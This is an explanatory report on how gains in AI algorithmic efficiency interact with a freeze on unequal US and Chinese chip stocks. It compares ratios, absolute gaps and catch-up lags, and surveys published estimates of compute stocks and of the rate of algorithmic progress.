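# Ratios, absolute gaps and thresholds when AI efficiency gains multiply unequal chip stocks

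## Unequal chip stocks, efficiency gains and what a freeze holds fixed

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, so a country's chip supply is a rough guide to how much AI it can build and use. Chips are also physical objects that only a few firms can make, which makes them a natural target for an agreement between rivals who want to slow AI development. The simplest such agreement is a freeze, in which each side keeps the chips it has and adds no more. But a freeze does not stop researchers from finding better methods, which get more out of every chip already in place.

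Suppose side A holds 10 units of chips and side B holds 1. Both stop adding chips, and over the next year better methods make every chip on both sides go three times as far. A can now do what would have taken 30 units at the start, and B what would have taken 3. A still has ten times as much as B, but its lead, counted in starting units, has grown from 9 to 27. Another year of the same would take it to 81. Both the constant ratio and the growing gap are correct descriptions, and B's negotiators have to work out which one should worry them.

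### What the chips do, and what makes them go further

Compute means the computing work that goes into making and running AI models. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer uses some of it for training, the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does its job well. Some goes to experiments, many of them small training runs that test an idea before the developer tries it in a large one. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. With more chips, a developer can run more copies of a model at once.

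The experiments matter because they produce better methods. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. The group also modelled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold while the chip supply stays the same. Progress speeds up only 25 times, because the researchers need chips to test their ideas. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a side with few chips cannot easily make up for the shortage with talented researchers.

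Chipmakers, meanwhile, improve the hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and its 2024 B200 at 2,250 trillion. A country that swaps each H100 for a B200 has the same number of chips but more than twice the compute. For this reason, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each. Under a freeze that uses this definition, the swap would count as growth.

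Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets the same compute produce a better model. A developer can apply a new training method to every chip it already has without changing the number an inspector would count. This progress also doesn't depend on a growing stock of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, considers in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) what would happen if the leading companies could no longer expand their compute as fast. It sees no reason to expect progress to halt, partly because the companies could still research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

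Analysts combine chips and methods into one number, effective compute, by multiplying physical compute by an efficiency multiplier. The multiplier is how many times further a unit of compute goes than it did on a chosen starting date. With a multiplier of 3, one unit of compute yields a model that would have taken 3 units with the old methods. The gap grows because a tripling adds the equivalent of two units for every unit a side already holds, which gives A the equivalent of 20 new units and B the equivalent of 2.

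All this assumes that both sides get the same gains. The AI Futures Project gives some reason to expect roughly that. Developers learn from each other's papers and products, hire each other's researchers and steal each other's secrets, and the group thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of one another. But governments could tighten security, and A has ten times as many chips to run experiments on. B should test the assumption of equal gains before signing.

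### Grandfathering, and why the smaller side might object

A freeze that lets each side keep what it held on the starting date relies on grandfathering. This is attractive in practice because nobody has to destroy anything, and the parties need to agree only on what each of them has, not on what a fair division would be.

In exchange for that convenience, B gives up the chance to catch up in chips, and from then on every shared improvement in methods adds ten times as much effective compute to A's total as to B's. B may also wonder about A's motives. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a September 2026 commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, makes the case for restraint to an American audience under a title that would hardly reassure a Chinese negotiator. Phillips-Robins and Tan want export rules that would fix the American advantage in compute at a favourable level,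 and a grandfathered freeze would do much the same by treaty.

Still, B has to compare the freeze with what would happen without one, and for the next few years that comparison may favour signing. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned exports and nobody smuggled. With smuggling, the figure fell to about 12. When the existing stocks stand at 10 to 1 and new chips arrive at 12 or 31 to 1, the ratio between the stocks gets worse for B every year, and a freeze would prevent that.

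Export policy can change this quickly. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, and Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the rules issued in January could allow as many as 2 million sales. Domestic production looks like a slower way for China to get more chips. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project expects significant amounts of Chinese-made chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls as loosely as now, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. A freeze of two or three years might therefore deprive B of rather few chips, while a permanent one would also deprive it of the domestic chips expected in the 2030s.

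### How unequal the stocks are

The United States and China are the obvious real-world candidates for A and B, and published estimates of the ratio between them range from 5 to 1 to more than 20 to 1. The AI Futures Project put the 2024 shares of advanced AI chips at about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, a ratio of 5 to 1, and expected little change through 2027. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1. A month later, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. The most recent estimate is lower. In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that America has roughly seven times China's compute capacity.

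These estimates do not form a trend because they differ in whether they count chips by location, owner or user. For a single chip, all three can be in different countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), for instance, counted by location when it reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most detailed public count of China's chips. It adds up four sources of supply to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses every chip as a fraction or multiple of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents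 by the end of 2025, so those five hold at least 14 million. The ratio of that figure to ChinaTalk's running total changes as each source of supply is added.

| What counts as China's stock | Running total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Ratio, with the US at 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 | 12 to 1 |
| Adding chips from other Chinese makers | 1.4 | 10 to 1 |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.8 | 8 to 1 |
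| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 5 to 1 |

The top row is close to a separate finding by Epoch AI that Chinese companies own just over 5% of world AI compute, a figure that excludes smuggled and rented chips and counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei products. The bottom row counts some chips twice, since Chinese firms rent part of their capacity from the same American companies that make up the 14 million. The 14 million is also a minimum, because other American firms own chips too. Even with these caveats, the choice of what to include can move the ratio from 12 to 5 when everyone agrees on the underlying chip counts. The running example's 10 to 1 is a reasonable approximation for ownership, but it is probably too high for what Chinese developers can actually use.

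### Why nobody knows the numbers well

Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes also differ. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, which value Huawei's better chip at about three-quarters of an H100 and its older one at about a third, the difference of 600,000 chips is worth between 200,000 and 460,000 H100-equivalents. An investors' blog, AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), relays figures from the market researcher IDC that are hard to reconcile with the administration's estimate. They show Huawei shipping more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Stockpiles may explain part of the difference. IFP notes that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found processor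 parts from Taiwan, so shipments could have exceeded what Chinese factories were making.

Smuggling is even harder to estimate because smugglers hide it. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single case can change such estimates considerably. While ChinaTalk was preparing its count, news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, which raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

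Rented computing is the largest unknown, and it is mostly legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all such rentals is about 1 million H100-equivalents. King's range runs from 670,000, roughly what press reports support, to 9 million, all that King thinks is commercially available to rent, and King considers the low end more likely. A freeze would miss these rentals whether it limited chips inside China's borders or chips owned by Chinese companies.

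Some of the chips sold are not yet running, and others have stopped working. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. ChinaTalk made no deduction for worn-out chips, and Phillips-Robins and Tan list chip lifespan among the quantities analysts still have to estimate. Lifespan would matter more under a freeze than it does now. If the agreement forbids replacements, both stocks shrink as chips fail, and the stock with older or less reliable chips shrinks faster.

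H100-equivalents can misstate how well a chip performs in practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the unit compares the 8-bit operations per second that chips can perform on paper. By that measure, the 1.5 million H20 chips that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls and sold to China amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. The unit overstates Huawei's 910C, which has about three-quarters of an H100's speed on paper. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that put it at about 60%.

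ChinaTalk's overall 90% range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, reflects some of these doubts. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the stock from the compute that Chinese models seem to need, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after finishing, so their agreement is mildly encouraging, although the second admits to a good deal of guessing and says they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's range puts the ratio of American to Chinese stocks anywhere between about 3 to 1 and 8 to 1. That is too uncertain for a freeze, and the parties would need declarations and inspections to establish the stocks they were freezing.

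### A country's total and its largest project

Even a perfect national count of chips wouldn't show how they are divided among developers, but a single organisation trains a leading model, using the chips it can get. The AI Futures Project argues that strength in AI depends on how much compute one project can concentrate. It estimates that in 2024 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Epoch AI's later figures put OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is close to ChinaTalk's total for all chips physically in China, and it fits an estimate reported in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

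In America too, a company that owns chips may not devote them all to one project. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, but it rents many of them out and needs others for its ordinary products. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of the total.

China's stock is scattered as well. Blablová and Rahman describe an industry split between dozens of developers, with much of the compute going to inference. The state has tried to pool some of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national computing network, launched in 2022, that is meant to share capacity across the country. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China goes further and gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project. That project has 10% of the world's chips, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The American lead is then 5 to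 1 between the countries but 2 to 1 or less between their largest projects.

The same thing can happen in the running example. If five companies share A's 10 units equally and B puts its single unit into one project, the ratio between the largest projects is 2 to 1. A could then merge its five companies' stocks and bring the ratio back to 10 to 1. A freeze on national totals permits both moves, because neither adds a chip. Companies already shift capacity like this for commercial reasons. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

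## Calculating the ratio, the absolute gap and the time lag

Suppose that inspectors have settled the counting disputes and that each side can use all its chips. A's stock, K_A, stays at 10 units throughout the freeze, and B's stock, K_B, stays at 1. The efficiency multiplier, M(t), equals 1 on the day the freeze begins and rises with time t. For now, both sides have the same multiplier. Each side's effective compute is its stock times the multiplier.

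### The ratio and the absolute gap

To get the ratio, divide A's effective compute by B's:

K_A × M(t) ÷ (K_B × M(t)) = K_A ÷ K_B = 10

The multiplier cancels, so the ratio stays at 10 however fast methods improve. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that a tenfold difference in compute between AI companies remains tenfold when a new technique helps them all equally.

To get the absolute gap, subtract B's effective compute from A's:

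K_A × M(t) − K_B × M(t) = M(t) × (K_A − K_B) = 9 × M(t)

The multiplier stays in the formula for the absolute gap, so the gap grows exactly as fast as methods improve. In the running example, the multiplier triples every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a similar historical rate, a doubling about every eight months.

| Year | Multiplier | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Ratio | Absolute gap (starting-date units) |
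|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 27 | 10 | 243 |

Some analysts prefer to compare logarithms, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of effective compute is ln K_A + ln M(t) for A and ln K_B + ln M(t) for B. Better methods add the same amount to both, so the difference stays at ln 10, or about 2.3 (exactly 1 in base-10 logarithms). This logarithmic gap is the ratio in another form. A and B appear as parallel lines on a chart with a logarithmic scale, but the gap between them widens on an ordinary scale. Two negotiators who agree on every number could therefore disagree about whether B is falling behind if each looks at a different chart.

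Economists have the same disagreement about incomes. Ravallion (2004), in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate*, imagines two households with incomes of $1,000 and $10,000. If both incomes double, the richer household still has ten times as much, but the difference between them grows from $9,000 to $18,000. In surveys of university students that Ravallion cites, 60% judged inequality by ratios and 40% by absolute differences, and neither group was making a mistake. Ravallion also suggests that inequalities in power arguably have more to do with absolute differences in income than with relative ones. That would support B's worry about the growing gap, but Ravallion mentions it only in passing, gives no evidence for it, and is discussing income rather than effective compute.

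### The time lag

B can also ask how long it will take to reach the level that A has now. Call this time L. After L years B's effective compute has to equal A's present effective compute:

K_B × M(t + L) = K_A × M(t)

Rearranging gives M(t + L) ÷ M(t) = K_A ÷ K_B. In other words, B has to wait until the multiplier has grown by a factor equal to the ratio, which here is 10. If the multiplier grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that M(t) = e^(gt), the left side becomes e^(gL), and taking logarithms gives the time lag:

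L = ln(K_A ÷ K_B) ÷ g

When efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or 2.1 years. This matches the table, where A starts with 10 units of effective compute and B has 9 units after two years. B passes 10 about five weeks later.

If efficiency instead rises tenfold every year, the growth rate is ln 10 and the lag falls to exactly one year. After three years A has 10,000 units and B has 1,000, so the absolute gap is 9,000 rather than 243. Faster progress has made the gap 37 times as wide and cut the lag by more than half, while the ratio has stayed at 10.

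Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, worked out this relationship for wages and living standards. In one example, men's average real wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 level seven years earlier. Faster growth for both would have shortened the seven-year lag without changing the 37% difference. Sicherl warns against treating this as an excuse to leave the disparity in place.

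B also has reason to be cautious about a shorter lag. At either rate of progress, A has ten times B's effective compute, and a shorter lag means only that B reaches A's current level sooner. That helps B when A needs a fixed amount of time to do something. If A's armed forces need eighteen months to test and deploy a new system, a lag of 2.1 years lets them finish before B has the effective compute to build its own version, but a lag of one year does not. Even with the shorter lag, A will have moved on to something better by the time B has that compute.

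The lag is also less sensitive than the ratio to errors in counting chips. The estimates of American and Chinese stocks gave ratios between 5 and 12, depending on what counts as Chinese. If efficiency triples every year, those ratios correspond to lags between about 1.5 and 2.3 years. Inspectors who got the ratio wrong by a factor of two would misjudge the lag by about seven and a half months.

### Why a freeze can lengthen the lag

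A freeze can put B further behind in time even if the ratio stays the same. Suppose that before the freeze both stocks doubled every year while methods improved threefold. Effective compute then grew sixfold a year on each side, and the lag was ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or 1.3 years. Once the freeze begins, only the methods improve, and the lag becomes 2.1 years. On the day of signing, B's negotiators might see that A was at B's present level 1.3 years earlier and assume that B will reach A's present level in another 1.3 years, which would be almost ten months too soon. Sicherl distinguishes these backward-looking and forward-looking distances because the first is already known, while the second depends on future growth.

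The same freeze slows the growth of the absolute gap considerably. After three years, the gap is 243 units with the freeze, compared with 1,944 without it (2,160 for A minus 216 for B). A can accurately call the agreement a large concession, but B is also right to object that it will now take longer to reach any level A has already reached.

The freeze may also slow the multiplier's growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. In its model, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last, so the multiplier can grow at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If that compute is fixed, the multiplier's growth rate falls towards zero.

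In one simple case of their equation, the multiplier rises by a fixed amount each year. If that amount is 2, the multiplier goes from 1 to 3, 5 and 7 instead of 3, 9 and 27. On the first day of the freeze, B is 4.5 years behind. Three years later A has 70 units, and B won't reach that level for another 31.5 years. The ratio has stayed at 10, and the absolute gap has grown only to 63. B might have found both figures reassuring even though its lag had grown sevenfold. The main version of the model leaves out the contribution of human and AI researchers, so it may overstate the slowdown. But the formula for L holds only if the growth rate is steady, and a freeze on chips is one of the things most likely to disturb that rate.

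The lag also depends on where B's improvements come from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy. Using a shared multiplier assumes that ideas continue to be shared. If A's researchers supply most of those ideas and A's government then imposes secrecy, B's lag will be longer than the formula gives.

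### What the gap is a gap in

The absolute gap grows from 9 to 243 only when it is measured in starting-date effective compute. Counted in chips, it stays at 9 throughout the freeze. It also stays at 9 if the unit is what one unit of chips can do with the latest methods, because that unit grows as the methods improve. The gap in starting-date effective compute also depends on which starting date is chosen. If the parties had set the multiplier to 1 a year earlier, the same two stocks would show a gap of 27 on the first day and 729 after three years. The ratio and the lag don't depend on the starting date.

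Starting-date units measure effective compute by how much compute developers would need to reach the same level by scaling up the methods of the starting date, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Hernandez and Brown (2020) use this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimate that between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold and each unit of compute became 25 times as effective, which together give a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Similarly, a 243-unit lead for A after three years means that B would need 243 more units of chips to match A if both sides had only the methods of the first day.

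Although neither side will be using those methods, a government has reason to care about the gap when the old methods could already do a job that is worth doing more of. Suppose one unit of chips can translate a million intercepted messages a day when the freeze begins, and the translation model becomes three times as efficient to run each year. After three years, A can translate 270 million messages a day and B 27 million. If A's intelligence service collects 500 million a day, the extra 243 million translations are a real advantage, much larger than the 9 million it had at the start.

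If each service collects only 20 million messages, both can read all of them by the third year, and the gap has no effect on this job. A had an advantage at the start, when it could translate 10 million messages and B only a million, but it lost that advantage while the absolute gap was growing. The gap in starting-date units therefore matters to a government only while the government can still use the additional work, which has to be checked for each job.

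The absolute gap is harder to interpret for training. A side that uses 270 units to train a model gets one model, and it would be strange to call that model 243 units better than its rival's. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, more effective compute for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more for inference mostly increases the number of AI workers doing them. The absolute gap is a natural measure for the number of workers. To compare the range of tasks, one first needs to know how capability responds to effective compute, and it may depend more on each tenfold increase than on each added unit.

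Hernandez and Brown measured reductions in the compute needed to train models, and they had much less evidence about the compute needed to run them. A negotiator who applies a training multiplier to the translation example assumes that both fall at the same rate.

The unit also becomes less meaningful as methods move further from the original ones. Hernandez and Brown say that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to play Go as well as the later AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more. They warn that such comparisons sometimes produce an astronomical number without much meaning, and they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead. A gap of 243 after three years is still easy to interpret. After ten years of tripling, the gap would be over 500,000, an amount of obsolete computing that nobody would ever build.

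### When the two sides improve at different rates

So far both sides have had the same multiplier. If A's multiplier is M_A and B's is M_B, the ratio becomes (K_A × M_A) ÷ (K_B × M_B), and the absolute gap becomes K_A × M_A − K_B × M_B.

Suppose B insists that the absolute gap must not grow beyond 9 units. After a year, A's multiplier has risen from 1 to 3 and A has 30 units of effective compute. B then needs 21 units, and since it has only one unit of chips, its multiplier has to reach 21. The ratio is now 30 to 21, or 1.43. After two years A has 90 units and B needs 81, so the ratio falls to 1.11. After three years it is 270 to 261, or 1.03. In general, a constant gap of 9 makes the ratio equal to 1 plus 9 divided by B's effective compute, so the ratio approaches 1 as B's effective compute grows. A will therefore correctly see B's demand as a demand for near parity within about two years,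 though B may think of it as a modest request to keep things as they are.

B could hardly meet the condition through its own research, because it would need seven times A's efficiency after one year and nine times after two. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for a given capability, so a sevenfold difference between two companies is possible. A whole country is less likely to gain that much on its rival in a single year. If the methods stay shared, B could meet the condition only if the difference between the two chip stocks shrank from 9 units to 3 after one year, 1 after two and a third of a unit after three, so the stocks could not stay frozen.

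A more modest advantage for B has a surprising effect on the absolute gap. Let A's efficiency triple every year and B's quadruple.

| Year | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 270 | 64 | 4.2 | 206 |
| 5 | 2,430 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 1,406 |
| 7 | 21,870 | 16,384 | 1.3 | 5,486 |
| 8 | 65,610 | 65,536 | 1.0 | 74 |

B catches up steadily in relative terms, but the absolute gap grows for about seven years and then almost disappears in the eighth. Sicherl's formula for the time to equality also gives about eight years. It divides the logarithm of the starting ratio by the difference between the two growth rates: 2.30 ÷ (1.39 − 1.10). Anyone who watched only the absolute gap would conclude that B was falling further behind until shortly before it drew level. If the treaty let B withdraw whenever the gap passed some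 limit, B could leave while it was catching up.

If the rates are reversed, so that A's efficiency quadruples each year while B's triples, then after three years A has 640 units and B has 27. The ratio rises from 10 to about 24 without either side adding a chip, and the time B needs to reach A's current level grows from 2.1 to 2.9 years.

In another possible case, B gets every new method, but six months late. Its multiplier stays at 1 for the first half-year and then triples annually like A's. The ratio rises from 10 to 17.3 during those six months and stays there. The time lag grows by the length of the delay, to 2.6 years. At this rate of progress, a six-month delay raises the ratio as much as losing 42% of B's chips would.

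### Errors to check for

Most mistakes in these calculations are easy to make and easy to find:

- Subtracting quantities in different units. After three years B has 27 units of effective compute, and A still has 10 units of chips. Subtracting one from the other puts B ahead by 17.
- Using the yearly multiple as the growth rate. Dividing ln 10 by 3 gives a lag of nine months. The correct divisor is ln 3, and the lag is 2.1 years.
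- Reading a constant ratio as a constant lag. The two go together only while the multiplier grows at a steady rate.
- Reading a constant gap as a constant lag. In Gan's model both sides pause their capabilities but keep adding compute. The capability gap doesn't change, yet the time the follower would need to catch up if it cheated falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two.
- Changing the starting date halfway. A gap of 9 from one starting date and a gap of 729 from an earlier one do not show an 81-fold increase.
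- Counting one gain twice. Chips do more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers. If the chip count already uses the faster rate, the multiplier shouldn't include the same speed-up. Hernandez and Brown left gains from lower precision out of their estimate.
- Multiplying gains that apply to different jobs. A method that doubles efficiency at writing code and another that triples it at reading images do not make any single job six times as efficient.
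- Applying a multiplier from one scale to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured progress depends strongly on the amount of compute and on the older method chosen for comparison, so a figure from small models may be wrong for A's largest ones.

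## Estimating the efficiency multiplier and checking whether both sides get it

The running example assumes that efficiency triples every year. Most published estimates fall between about 3 and 60 times a year. B needs 2.1 years to reach A's present level at 3 times a year, but less than seven months at 60. The estimates vary so widely partly because the data are poor, and partly because researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for two different things.

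### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, separates the two. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a developer first reaches it. Anyone can measure it directly from models' release dates, training compute and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

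Frontier progress is the rate at which the best models would improve through better methods alone. To express it as a multiplier, researchers need to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. No developer pays for a very large training run with outdated methods just to find out, so researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

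Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that a capability is achievable, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can train their own models on the leader's outputs. But frontier progress could also be faster. If extra compute improves the best models only slightly, even a modest improvement from better methods is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

A negotiator needs both rates. B's time lag depends on catch-up progress, because B can match A's present level once the compute needed to reach it has fallen tenfold. The absolute gap grows with frontier progress, because it compares what the two sides can do with the latest methods. Using 60 for both rates would give a gap of 1.9 million starting-date units after three years, instead of the 243 in the running example.

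### How researchers arrive at their numbers

The LessWrong post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), it takes every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. At a score of 20, for example, eight models released between March 2023 and July 2025 show the required compute falling 8.6-fold a year. The median across all the scores is 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

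One score, 45, has a large effect on that average because the compute needed to reach it seems to fall almost 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached 45 first, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Methods had not improved that much in a week. Without that score, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25, so the median of 16 is the safer figure. The author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

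Running a model can use up some of the compute saved in training it. The post compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperforms it. But it works through problems at length before answering, so it costs more to run than the older model, even though it is smaller. Under a freeze, training and running models draw on the same chips, so B would gain less from such a model than the training figures suggest.

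For jobs that mostly involve running models, such as the translation example, prices are a better guide. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of achieving a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

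Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated frontier progress instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share their methods but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would mean multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), so the yearly efficiency gain is about sixfold.

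The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. When k is low, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the estimated contribution of methods is larger. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Differences between developers can also distort the estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month doubling time, treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. This overstates progress if developers with better methods tend to use less compute, and understates it if they tend to use more. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the first paper's estimate.

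The eight-month figure also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and this post-training has produced much of the recent improvement. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency across all training grows 10-fold each year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

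If that guess of 10 times a year were right, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with various combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

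| Estimate | What it tracks | Efficiency gain per year | B's lag at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining of the largest models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark results of leading models | 6 | 1.3 years |
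| Epoch AI | All training (best guess) | 10 | 1 year |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| The same post, weighted average | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 57 | 7 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of 3× or 4× a year, including a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They agree less than they appear to, because one measures pretraining and another measures prices. An annual multiplier between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for estimating how fast the gap grows. The catch-up median is more relevant to B's lag, if B can keep learning from A's models.

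### OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides a newer kind of evidence, a leading company's own record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text.

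OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

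The figures don't establish that the efficiency multiplier is growing seven times as fast, because they show loss by date, and an efficiency gain compares two amounts of compute. To calculate one, an outsider would need the compute used to train each model and a curve showing what loss OpenAI's older methods would have reached with more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates.

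One explanation attributes much of the acceleration to added compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements and then caught up on the compute it had not been using. gw offers this only as a default explanation for others to improve on. If it is right, a freeze would prevent another catch-up in compute, and the backlog of research could be used only once.

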